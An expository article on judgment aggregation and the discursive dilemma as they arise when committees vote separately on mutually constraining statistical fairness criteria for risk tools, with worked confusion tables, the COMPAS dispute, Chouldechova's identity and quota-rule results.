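# Judgment aggregation and the discursive dilemma in voting on fairness criteria

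## Fairness criteria and the problem of voting on linked questions

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' views on several connected questions into one set of views. The field grew out of the discursive dilemma, a puzzle about majority voting. Even if every member holds consistent opinions and votes honestly on each question, the majority's answers can contradict one another.

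Statistical fairness criteria raise this puzzle in practice. Courts, lenders, employers and hospitals use computer tools to predict what will happen to people or what they will do. A fairness criterion is a condition on how a tool's correct and mistaken predictions are distributed across groups. The various criteria are mathematically linked, so accepting some can rule out others. A city council or hospital board deciding which criteria a tool must meet may naturally take a separate majority vote on each.

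### Scores, flags and errors

A risk score is a number that expresses how likely an outcome is for a given person, such as a defendant being arrested again or a borrower defaulting. Whoever acts on the score usually picks a threshold, and the tool then works as a yes/no classifier that flags everyone above the threshold and no one else. Once the outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four categories. A flagged person is a true positive if the outcome occurred and a false positive if it did not. An unflagged person is a false negative if the outcome occurred and a true negative if it did not. A confusion table shows the number of people in each category. Here is one for two invented groups of 100 people each.

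| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with the outcome | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Group A, without the outcome | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Group B, with the outcome | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Group B, without the outcome | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the predicted outcome. It is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. Most common criteria compare one or two other shares between the groups, all of which can be calculated from the counts.

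| Criterion | What it requires | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | Among people without the outcome, the tool wrongly flags the same share in each group | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Equal false negative rates | Among people with the outcome, the tool wrongly misses the same share in each group | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Equalized odds | Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates together | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
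| Predictive parity | Among flagged people, the same share has the outcome in each group (equal positive predictive value, or PPV) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Demographic parity | The tool flags the same share of each group | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

So this tool satisfies equalized odds but fails predictive parity and demographic parity. Each criterion addresses someone's concern. A defendant who would never have reoffended cares about the false positive rate, because it measures the risk that people like him are jailed needlessly. A patient whose illness a screening tool misses cares about the false negative rate. An official who sees only the flag will want it to mean the same thing for every group, as predictive parity requires. Demographic parity is most relevant to hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair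 prediction with disparate impact*, finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending and sets it aside.

Calibration concerns the score itself. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition, which is that a share *s* of the people with score *s* have the outcome. As a fairness criterion, this must hold within each group. If the tool above gives every flagged person a score of 0.8 and everyone else 0.2, the scores are calibrated in group A, where 40 of the 50 flagged people and 10 of the 50 others have the outcome. In group B the scores are much too high, since only half of the flagged people and about 6 percent of the others (4 of 68) have the outcome.

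Chouldechova works with a weaker form of calibration, in which people with the same score must have the outcome equally often in both groups, whatever that frequency is. This form suits scores that run from 1 to 10 and are not meant as probabilities. Neither form guarantees predictive parity. Two groups may both be calibrated at scores of 0.6 and 0.9, but if most flagged people in one group scored 0.9 and most in the other scored 0.6, the share of flagged people who have the outcome will differ between the groups.

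### The COMPAS dispute

The criteria became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and checked who was arrested again within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low, and ProPublica counted anyone with a higher score as flagged.

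ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (45 percent), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not (23 percent). Among defendants who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had low scores. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

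Northpointe answered that its scores meant the same for both groups. Accounts differ on which criterion the company was using. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, describe the reply as an appeal to calibration. Chouldechova reports that Northpointe relied on predictive parity and that a separate group of critics, Flores and colleagues, argued from calibration. In her own analysis, COMPAS comes close to satisfying both criteria. Even ProPublica's counts largely support the company, because 63 percent of flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white defendants reoffended.

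The gap in error rates remains at a higher threshold for flagging defendants, which some critics thought ProPublica should have used. Chouldechova found a significant imbalance when she counted only scores above 7, and when ProPublica tried the same cutoff, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data set raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The predictive values of 63 and 59 percent are probably too high, because the extra reoffenders in the data make flags look more accurate than they were.

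Arrest data also do not measure offences directly. If the police arrest one group more readily than another, the recorded base rates will reflect that. Zehlike and colleagues note that criteria of this kind take the recorded outcome as "ground truth", and they cite the worry that such criteria can perpetuate a bias already in the record.

Better data would not have settled the dispute. In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds. Each side had chosen one criterion and measured it more or less correctly. Which criterion should govern bail decisions is a different question, because fairness, as Chouldechova writes, is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". In public institutions, groups often decide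 such questions by voting.

### From the doctrinal paradox to the discursive dilemma

Studies of courts first revealed the problem with such votes. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) gives an example in which three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges see the case as follows.

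| | Was there a valid contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No judge on this court has made a logical error. Under the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on the two component questions and the law determines the result, so the defendant loses. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on liability, without stating their reasons, and the defendant wins by two votes to one. The law professors Kornhauser and Sager called this conflict the doctrinal paradox.

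Kornhauser and Sager first illustrated the paradox in *Unpacking the Court* (1986), with a criminal appeal on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury. One of the three judges accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If the court votes on each ground separately, both fail and the conviction stands, although a majority of the judges would reverse it. Kornhauser and Sager thought this result unfair to the defendant, but they also saw some merit in voting issue by issue, because it helps a court treat like cases alike. They later recommended, in *The One and the Many* (1993), that judges face the paradox openly when it arises and hold a "metavote" on which way of voting to use.

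According to Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), the political philosopher Philip Pettit observed that the two procedures can conflict in any deliberating group, such as an expert committee or a parliament, and not just in a court. He also shifted attention from that conflict to the whole set of propositions that the majority accepts. In the contract case, the majority accepts "there was a valid contract", "there was a breach", "the defendant is liable if and only if both hold" and "the defendant is not liable", which cannot all be true. It then no longer matters which propositions are premises and which is the conclusion, so a theory can treat them all alike. Mongin grants that this may be a questionable simplification for lawyers, who care about the difference.

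An example from *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) shows that the discursive dilemma depends little on legal doctrine. The members of a government consider whether it can afford a budget deficit, whether it should spend more on health care if it can afford a deficit, and whether it should spend more on health care. One third say yes to all three. Another third think the deficit is affordable but reject both the conditional and the extra spending. The last third accept the conditional but think the deficit is unaffordable and oppose the spending. Each position is consistent, but the majority judgments together are not, which is the general form of the dilemma. Two thirds think a deficit is affordable, two thirds think an affordable deficit calls for more health spending, and two thirds oppose more health spending.

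List and Pettit gave the problem a formal model in 2002, and most later work uses its vocabulary. The agenda is the set of propositions, with their negations, that a group must judge. A judgment set is the part of the agenda that a member or the group accepts. It is complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either the proposition or its negation. It is consistent if all its propositions can be true together, given any background constraint such as the law of contract. A minimal inconsistent set is an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if any one proposition is removed. In the contract case, with the law as background, "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" form such a set. An aggregation rule takes in the judgment sets of all members and returns one for the group. The most familiar such rule is proposition-by-proposition majority voting. List and Pettit's first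 theorem showed that many other rules must fail in ways similar to majority voting.

### What a vote on a fairness criterion decides

A committee on fairness has an agenda of sentences such as "the tool must have equal false positive rates", together with their negations. A yes vote means that the rule will require the criterion, and a no vote means only that it will not. A tool may still satisfy a criterion that the rule does not require, by luck or as a side effect of something else. For example, a member who votes against requiring demographic parity for a bail tool is not asking for a tool that flags one group more often than the other.

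Votes on fairness criteria may express preferences rather than judgments, a distinction Kornhauser and Sager drew in 1986. If one person says "I prefer meat" and another says "I prefer fish", their claims do not conflict, and neither has a reason to reconsider. If they say "meat is healthier" and "fish is healthier", at least one of them is wrong. People who argue about fairness criteria usually talk in the second way, as if their opponents were mistaken about what justice demands. Even if these disagreements are matters of taste, the theory is still useful, because "accepting" a proposition can mean either believing it or wanting it to be true, as List points out, and because whether a given list of criteria can be met together is a matter of fact.

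A committee can write three requirements into a regulation without contradiction on paper, but there may be no tool that can meet them all. A set of criteria is therefore consistent if a single non-trivial predictor could satisfy all of them on the population in question. A predictor is non-trivial if its flags are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and if it flags people with the outcome more often than people without it. This condition is needed because a tool that flags everybody is useless, yet satisfies equalized odds and demographic parity in any population.

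The arithmetic of base rates determines which combinations of answers the committee can consistently give, as contract law does for the three judges. Unlike contract law, which is the same for every defendant in the court's jurisdiction, base rates vary with the population, so the same list of criteria may be consistent in one county and inconsistent in another.

The fairness agenda also differs from the judges' agenda in how inconsistency can arise. In the contract case, the inconsistency depends on a negative verdict, the finding that the defendant is not liable. On a fairness agenda, it can come only from the criteria the committee accepts, because leaving a criterion out of the rule excludes no tool. A committee that rejected every criterion would have a complete and consistent judgment set, but its rule would contain no fairness requirement.

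## How fairness criteria constrain one another

Researchers found conflicts between fairness criteria long before COMPAS. According to Smola and Smola, researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and proved that these could not all hold at once. For a committee voting on a yes/no tool, the most useful result is an equation from Chouldechova, which can be derived by counting alone.

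### Chouldechova's identity

Consider a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and write FPR and FNR for the tool's false positive and false negative rates in that group. Then *pN* people have the outcome. The tool misses a share FNR of them and flags the rest, which makes *pN* × (1 − FNR) true positives. Among flagged people, a share PPV has the outcome and a share 1 − PPV does not, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives. To get the false positive rate, divide by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number of people without the outcome. *N* cancels, which leaves:

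FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity holds for any tool with at least one true positive, fair or not, because it only rearranges the counts. For group A of the invented tool, whose base rate is 50 percent, it gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, which matches the confusion table.

A designer can change the last two factors by building a different tool or moving the threshold, but the population fixes the first, *p*/(1 − *p*). This is the number of people with the outcome for each person without it, which is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only this factor differs, so group A's false positive rate must be four times group B's. The table shows this case and the two alternatives.

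| Criteria the tool satisfies | False positive rate, A and B | False negative rate, A and B | PPV, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false negative rates and predictive parity | 20% and 5% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 80% |
| Equal false positive rates and predictive parity | 5% and 5% | 80% and 20% | 80% and 80% |
| Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 50% |

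This happens because only 20 people in group B have the outcome. A tool that finds 16 of them can make just 4 false positives if 80 percent of its flags must be right, and 4 is 5 percent of the 80 people without the outcome. In group A, the tool finds 40 of the 50 people with the outcome and can make 10 false positives, which is 20 percent of the 50 people without it. To lower group A's rate to 5 percent at the same PPV, the tool has to flag far fewer people there, and so misses 40 of the 50 who have the outcome.

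Each design treats different people unequally. Chouldechova analyzes a simple sentencing rule that gives flagged defendants the longest permitted penalty and all others the shortest. If the two penalties differ by a year, then under equal false negative rates and predictive parity, defendants in group A who would not have reoffended serve an average of 0.15 years (about eight weeks) longer than their counterparts in group B. Equal false positive rates would remove that gap but leave most of group A's future reoffenders unflagged. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive.

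The identity also shows that base rates alone do not account for the gap ProPublica found in COMPAS's false positive rates. In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so *p*/(1 − *p*) was 1.04 and 0.64, a ratio of 1.63. A tool with equal PPV and equal false negative rates on this population would have had a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9, the product of three factors: 1.63 from the base rates, 1.38 because COMPAS flagged 72 percent of Black reoffenders and only 52 percent of white ones, and 0.85 because its flags were slightly more accurate for Black defendants.

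All three criteria can hold if the base rates are equal, because the first factor is then the same in both groups. Smola and Smola show that when the base rates differ, a yes/no tool can satisfy all three only if it has no false positives or no true positives. A tool with no false positives can still miss people who have the outcome. Suppose it flags 10 of the 50 people with the outcome in group A, 4 of the 20 in group B, and nobody else. Its PPV is then 100 percent, its false positive rate zero and its false negative rate 80 percent in both groups. A tool with no true positives is wrong every time it flags someone. Neither kind counts as a non-trivial predictor.

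Some accounts name perfect prediction as the only exception apart from equal base rates. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, reaches that conclusion from a version of the identity that mistakenly uses FNR instead of 1 − FNR. That error would make group A's false positive rate 5 percent instead of 20. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, state the same exception, but their definition of predictive parity also requires unflagged people to have the outcome equally often in both groups. The cautious tool that flags only 10 people in group A and 4 in group B fails this broader test, because 40 of the 90 unflagged people in group A have the outcome (44 percent), compared with 16 of the 96 in group B (17 percent).

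### Adding demographic parity

The base rate *p* also affects the share of a group that a tool flags. That share is *p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where the first term covers people with the outcome and the second covers people without it. Under equalized odds both error rates are the same in the two groups, so the flagged shares differ by the difference in base rates times (1 − FNR − FPR). For the invented tool this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the gap between 50 and 32 percent. Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. If the base rates differ, the gap is zero only when 1 − FNR equals FPR, which means that the tool flags people with the outcome exactly as often as people without it and its flags carry no information about the outcome.

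A yes/no tool can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity, but then neither of its error rates can also be equal across groups, except in extreme cases. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B have the outcome, and the tool flags 20 people in each group, 16 of them correctly. The 4 false positives in each group come from 50 people without the outcome in group A and 80 in group B, so the false positive rates are 8 and 5 percent. These rates could match only if there were no false positives. Similarly, the 16 true positives are 32 percent of the people with the outcome in group A and 80 percent in group B, and these shares could match only if there were no true positives.

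Demographic parity is also compatible with either error-rate criterion alone.

| Criteria the tool satisfies | Share flagged, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | False negative rate, A and B | PPV, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and predictive parity | 20% and 20% | 8% and 5% | 68% and 20% | 80% and 80% |
| Demographic parity and equal false positive rates | 32% and 32% | 20% and 20% | 56% and 20% | 69% and 50% |
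| Demographic parity and equal false negative rates | 50% and 50% | 20% and 42.5% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 32% |

When base rates differ between groups, a non-trivial tool can satisfy any two of the following four criteria, but never three: equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, predictive parity and demographic parity. With more than two groups, the limit applies if any two of them have different base rates.

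These tables show only that suitable rates exist, and a designer may have to treat the groups differently to reach them. Smola and Smola mention a method by Hardt and colleagues that equalizes error rates by giving each group its own, partly random threshold. Baer and colleagues explain why equalized odds tends to need such measures. In their example, a lender predicts who will repay a loan. Repayment depends on the borrower's credit rating, which differs by race on average, and on the interest rate, which does not. A prediction based only on the interest rate satisfies demographic parity but generally fails equalized odds. Borrowers who repay are more likely to have had a favourable interest rate if they come from the group with lower ratings, so predictions differ by race among those who repay. To achieve equalized odds in this model, the lender must use race as an input and add random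 noise to some borrowers' predictions. Baer and colleagues conclude that the criterion is counterproductive in most realistic cases. Their argument assumes that the credit rating accurately reflects the chance of repayment, which critics of credit ratings may dispute.

A committee may also face a rule that forbids the tool to use race or sex. Kilbertus notes that American law calls decisions based explicitly on such attributes "disparate treatment". Under such a rule, a designer may be unable to satisfy two criteria together even if they are mathematically consistent.

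### Criteria for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved the best-known version of the conflict for scores. Their version combines calibration with two conditions on average scores. People without the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and the same must hold for people with the outcome. The two conditions on averages correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. If a tool gives only the scores 0 and 1, the average score of people without the outcome is its false positive rate.

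To prove this, let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Two of the conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. A group with base rate *p* has an overall average score of *x* + *p*(*y* − *x*), so the two groups' averages differ by the difference in base rates times (*y* − *x*). Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the averages must also differ by the difference in base rates. If the base rates differ, *y* − *x* must therefore be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with the outcome must score 1 and everyone without it must score 0. Only a perfect predictor satisfies all three conditions, unless the base rates are equal, in which case giving everyone the base rate as a score also satisfies them.

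The proof uses very little of what calibration requires. Zehlike and colleagues point out that the scores need only be right on average within each group, not at every score level. Smola and Smola report an even weaker condition from Stewart and colleagues (2024), under which each group's average score may differ from its base rate, as long as the difference is the same in both groups. The conflict therefore remains even if the scores overstate everyone's risk by five percentage points.

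A calibrated score can still satisfy part of equalized odds. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) treats *x* as the score's false positive rate and 1 − *y* as its false negative rate. For a calibrated score, the false negative rate is (1 − *p*)/*p* times the false positive rate. The two rates are therefore equal in group A, while in group B the false negative rate is four times the false positive rate. On a graph with the two rates as axes, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line, and the two lines meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. A designer can still choose a point on each line so that the groups have the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate or the same weighted sum of the two, but only one of these conditions can hold at a time.

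Equalizing even one error rate can make predictions much worse for one group. Suppose the best calibrated score for group A has false positive and false negative rates of 15 percent, and the best one for group B has a false positive rate of 5 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent. Pleiss and colleagues equalize a rate by making predictions worse for the group in which it is lower. For a randomly chosen part of that group, the tool reports the group's base rate instead of an individual score. To equalize the false negative rates at 20 percent, it must report the base rate for one in seven people in group A. To equalize the false positive rates at 15 percent, it must do so for two thirds of group B, which raises that group's false negative rate to 60 percent.

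Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated solution has lower error rates than theirs if the original scores were the best available. But they call their method unsatisfactory, because most practitioners would object to a court or hospital choosing at random whose information to ignore. They suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a relaxed version of both.

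Sometimes calibrated scores cannot satisfy even one condition, such as equal false positive rates. The least informative calibrated score gives everyone the base rate, which is 20 percent in group B, so no calibrated score for that group has a false positive rate above 20 percent. If the best calibrated score for group A gives 0.8 to flagged people and 0.2 to everyone else, as in the invented tool, its false positive rate in this sense is 32 percent. To equalize the two rates, the designer would first have to find better predictors for group A.

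Smola and Smola prove a single theorem about scores that covers the conflicts among demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. They require demographic parity and equalized odds to hold at every possible threshold, but use only the weaker form of calibration, in which a given score must imply the same chance of the outcome in both groups. If base rates differ, a score that satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds carries no information about the outcome. A score that satisfies equalized odds and calibration must perfectly separate people with the outcome from people without it. No score satisfies both demographic parity and calibration, because a calibrated score averages 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, whereas demographic parity requires the same average in both. Even perfect prediction violates demographic parity, since it flags 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of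 group B.

The words "at every possible threshold" matter when drafting a rule, because at a single threshold calibration is compatible with either of the other two criteria. The invented tool satisfies equalized odds, for example, and a designer can calibrate it within each group without changing any flags. Flagged people receive a score of 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and unflagged people receive 0.2 in group A and 0.06 in group B. Each score then matches the frequency of the outcome, apart from rounding, and a common threshold of 0.3 reproduces the original flags with their equal error rates.

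The same is possible for the tool that flags 20 people in each group. Flagged people score 0.8 in both groups. Unflagged people score 0.425 in group A, where 34 of the 80 have the outcome, and 0.05 in group B, where 4 of the 80 do. The tool then has calibrated scores, demographic parity and predictive parity. A regulation that requires calibrated scores and equalized odds can therefore be consistent or inconsistent, depending on whether equalized odds applies to the flags or to the scores.

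### Why a longer checklist does not guarantee fairness

Smola and Smola's main result is that no finite list of criteria can settle whether a tool is fair. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan about catching them all. In their framework, a criterion takes some quantity computed from each person's data, such as whether the tool flags that person, and requires its average to be the same in both groups. They represent the difference between the groups' data as an arrow and each criterion as a direction. A criterion holds if its direction is perpendicular to the arrow. If the groups' data differ at all, the arrow has some length, and its own direction defines a further criterion, which the tool violates.

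They also prove that, for every finite list of criteria, two groups can differ while every criterion holds, provided that people's data can take infinitely many values. They start with two identical groups, then give some kinds of people more weight in one group and others less. If the list has *m* criteria, the new weights must satisfy *m* + 1 equations, one for each criterion and one to keep the probabilities adding up to 1. With *m* + 2 kinds of people, there are more weights than equations, so the weights can always be changed without violating any criterion.

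This theorem holds even when base rates are equal, and it does not describe a conflict between criteria. A tool may satisfy every criterion on the list and still be unfair. For a committee, the theorem means that any agenda covers only some fairness concerns, so members can overlook a concern before they vote. It does not imply that any particular agenda is inconsistent.

How worrying this is depends on what one means by fairness. The theorem treats two groups as fully comparable only if their data have the same distribution, a much stricter standard than most people apply to a bail tool. The violated criterion may concern a difference that nobody cares about, and Smola and Smola accept that its importance depends on the application. They also point out that a limited class of criteria can be checked completely. For example, a committee that cares only about the averages of ten features needs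 only ten checks.

Their experiments suggest that a short list of criteria can capture most of the difference between groups. With criteria chosen to follow the main patterns of variation in the data, they needed 2 to capture all but a tenth of the squared difference between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, 12 for men and women in a standard income data set, and 30 for white and non-white respondents in Californian survey data. However, these criteria are statistical patterns and would mean little to a committee.

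### The minimal inconsistent sets

A list of criteria is inconsistent if and only if it contains a minimal inconsistent set. The table gives the minimal inconsistent sets that follow from the results above, assuming that base rates differ and that the criteria must hold exactly. The second assumption matters because a tool may nearly satisfy a set that it cannot satisfy fully. The last column describes the only tools that would satisfy every criterion in the set, and these tools are all either perfect or trivial under the definition of a non-trivial predictor.

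| Minimal inconsistent set | Size | Tools that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| **For flags** | | |
| Equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, predictive parity | 3 | Tools with no false positives or no true positives |
| Equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, demographic parity | 3 | Tools whose flags carry no information |
| Equal false positive rates, predictive parity, demographic parity | 3 | Tools with no false positives |
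| Equal false negative rates, predictive parity, demographic parity | 3 | Tools with no true positives |
| Equalized odds (as a single item), predictive parity | 2 | Tools with no false positives or no true positives |
| Equalized odds (as a single item), demographic parity | 2 | Tools whose flags carry no information |
| **For scores** | | |
| Calibration, equal average scores for people with the outcome, equal average scores for people without it | 3 | Perfect predictors |
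| Calibration, equalized odds at every threshold | 2 | Perfect predictors |
| Equalized odds at every threshold, demographic parity at every threshold | 2 | Scores that carry no information |
| Calibration, demographic parity at every threshold | 2 | None |

The size of a set of conflicting criteria depends partly on how the committee words its agenda. If equalized odds is a single item, it conflicts with predictive parity, and the set has two members. If the committee votes separately on false positive rates and false negative rates, the same conflict involves three items, any two of which are compatible. The wording affects whether separate majority votes can produce an inconsistent list, but not which tools are possible.

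## When separate majorities accept an incoherent set

A committee that votes separately on only two incompatible fairness criteria cannot accept both by majority if every member's own views are consistent. This applies to calibration and equalized odds, which people often describe as incompatible when base rates differ because no useful tool can then meet both.

### Why two conflicting criteria cannot both pass

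Suppose nine members vote separately on calibration and on equalized odds at every threshold, all knowing that base rates differ. Each criterion needs five votes to pass. If both pass, at least one member must have voted for both, because two majorities of five require ten votes and there are only nine members. That member voted for two criteria that only a perfect predictor can satisfy together. If no member votes for both, at most one criterion passes. The same is true of a committee of any size, because any two majorities share at least one member.

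By the same reasoning, a chair can work out from the tallies alone the minimum number of members who voted for both criteria. If *a* of *n* members vote for one criterion and *b* vote for the other, at least *a* + *b* − *n* vote for both. For example, if two conflicting criteria pass by 7–2 and 6–3, at least four of the nine members voted for both, and the chair can ask them why.

The argument fails when there is a third criterion. Equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and predictive parity cannot all be satisfied together, but any two of them can. Each pair of majorities still shares a member, but that member can consistently accept those two criteria and reject the third.

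### Counting approvals

Suppose *n* members vote on *k* criteria that form a minimal inconsistent set. If every member is consistent, each approves at most *k* − 1 of the criteria, so the committee casts at most *n*(*k* − 1) approvals. If each criterion needs *m* votes, all *k* can pass only if *km* ≤ *n*(*k* − 1). They therefore cannot all pass if the quota is more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members, which is one half for two criteria, two thirds for three and three quarters for four.

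If the threshold for passing a criterion is at or below that share, members whose own votes are consistent can still pass the whole incoherent set. This happens when each member rejects one criterion and the rejections are spread as evenly as possible. With nine members and three criteria, three members reject each criterion, so all three pass 6–3.

In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) prove a general version in which each proposition may have its own quota. The group's judgments are always consistent if and only if, for every minimal inconsistent set, the quotas add up to more than *n*(*k* − 1), where *n* is the number of voters and *k* is the number of propositions in the set. Simple majority voting therefore always produces consistent judgments if no minimal inconsistent set has more than two propositions. If one has three or more, majority voting can produce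 inconsistent judgments, apart from exceptions in committees of two or four. In a committee of two, a majority means both members, so the group accepts an inconsistent set only if each member does. In a committee of four, a majority means three, so three jointly inconsistent criteria would need nine approvals to pass, but four consistent members can cast at most eight.

These conditions depend on the agenda and the quotas, not on how members vote, so a clerk can check a draft ballot for minimal inconsistent sets of three or more propositions before the meeting.

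The number of approvals also limits how many incompatible criteria the committee can adopt. Suppose the agenda has four criteria for flags: equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, predictive parity and demographic parity. When base rates differ, a consistent member accepts at most two of them, so *n* members cast at most 2*n* approvals. Four majorities require more than 2*n* approvals, so the committee can never adopt all four criteria. It can still adopt three, even though at most two are compatible.

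The problem also requires more than half the members to accept two criteria. Three majorities among *n* members need more than 1.5*n* approvals in total, and consistent members approve at most two criteria each. If most members approve only one, the committee cannot accept all three.

### Splitting equalized odds into its parts

A committee of nine is choosing fairness criteria for a bail tool. Four members want equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Three want equal false positive rates and predictive parity, and two want equal false negative rates and predictive parity. All nine know that base rates differ across groups.

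| | Equal false positive rates | Equal false negative rates | Predictive parity | Equalized odds as one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 members | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 members | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2 members | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Passes 7–2 | Passes 6–3 | Passes 5–4 | Fails 4–5 |

In the invented population with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, a designer could build a tool that satisfies the pair of criteria that any one faction wants. But if the committee votes on the three criteria separately, it adopts all of them, and by Chouldechova's identity no non-trivial tool can satisfy all three. No member wants all three, so a proposal to adopt them together would lose 0–9. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) gives an example with the same pattern, in which three people each accept a different two of three premises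 and all reject the conclusion that requires all three.

If the ballot instead treats equalized odds as one item, that item fails 4–5, predictive parity passes 5–4, and the committee has a rule that a designer can meet. No member has changed their mind, and the two ballots differ only in whether the drafter combined the two error rates or listed them separately.

A committee could naturally list the conflicting fairness criteria on its ballot as three items or as two. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) presents the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved as a list of three items, and a committee that copies this list has a minimal inconsistent set of three. If it copies the shorter phrase "calibration and equalized odds", the set has only two items, and majorities cannot accept both as long as each voter is consistent.

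Researchers also use one half of equalized odds as a separate criterion. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, defines "equal opportunity" as equal false negative rates across groups. In his example, a positive prediction means that a prisoner will not reoffend. His false negatives are therefore people who would not reoffend but whom the tool predicts will, and in the COMPAS dispute these counted as false positives. Two members could vote for "equal opportunity" with opposite errors in mind. Kinney also cites a catalogue by Franklin and colleagues that contains 18 fairness metrics and 39 notions of fairness, so a drafter can divide the subject in many ways.

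Voting on each criterion separately protects a committee against some manipulation. Mongin explains that if the verdict on a proposition depends only on votes about that proposition, nobody can change it by adding or withdrawing other agenda items. Adding demographic parity to this ballot would not change the other three tallies. But Mongin also cites work by Cariani, Pauly and Snyder showing that the choice of language for the propositions can still influence the outcome. Replacing equalized odds with its two halves is such a change.

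Putting equalized odds on the ballot alongside its two component criteria does not help. The committee would then require equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates while declining to require equalized odds, which is the two together. This is the doctrinal paradox of the contract case, with the two error-rate criteria as the premises. List shows that it occurs exactly when each premise has a majority but fewer than half the members accept both. Here, seven of the nine members accept one premise, six accept the other, and four accept both. According to Nehring and Puppe's *Justifiable Group Choice* (2009), majority voting on a decision is consistent with majority voting on all the criteria for it only in trivial cases.

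The contradiction in the committee of nine depends on a single vote. If one supporter of predictive parity voted against it, the criterion would fail 4–5, and the committee would require only that both error rates be equal across groups. This rule, equalized odds, is consistent, but only four of the nine members want it. Separate votes can thus produce a consistent package that most members oppose.

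### Disagreement about base rates

The overlap argument assumes that members agree on which criteria conflict. For most pairs, whether they conflict depends on whether base rates differ, and members may disagree about this. In the committee below, each member accepts two of three propositions. "Equalized odds" again means equalized odds at every threshold.

| | Require calibration | Require equalized odds | Base rates differ |
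|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Member 1 might believe that both groups offend equally often and that the gap in the arrest records comes from policing. Someone who believes this can consistently require both criteria. The other two members accept the recorded gap as real but disagree about which criterion to keep. Separate majorities therefore accept each criterion and the fact that makes the two incompatible.

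The disagreement over base rates causes the same problem even if the ballot never mentions them. Members 1 and 2 vote for calibration, and members 1 and 3 vote for equalized odds, so both pass. Any two majorities must overlap, and here they share member 1, who sees no conflict between the criteria. If base rates differ, no imperfect tool can satisfy both of the criteria the committee has adopted.

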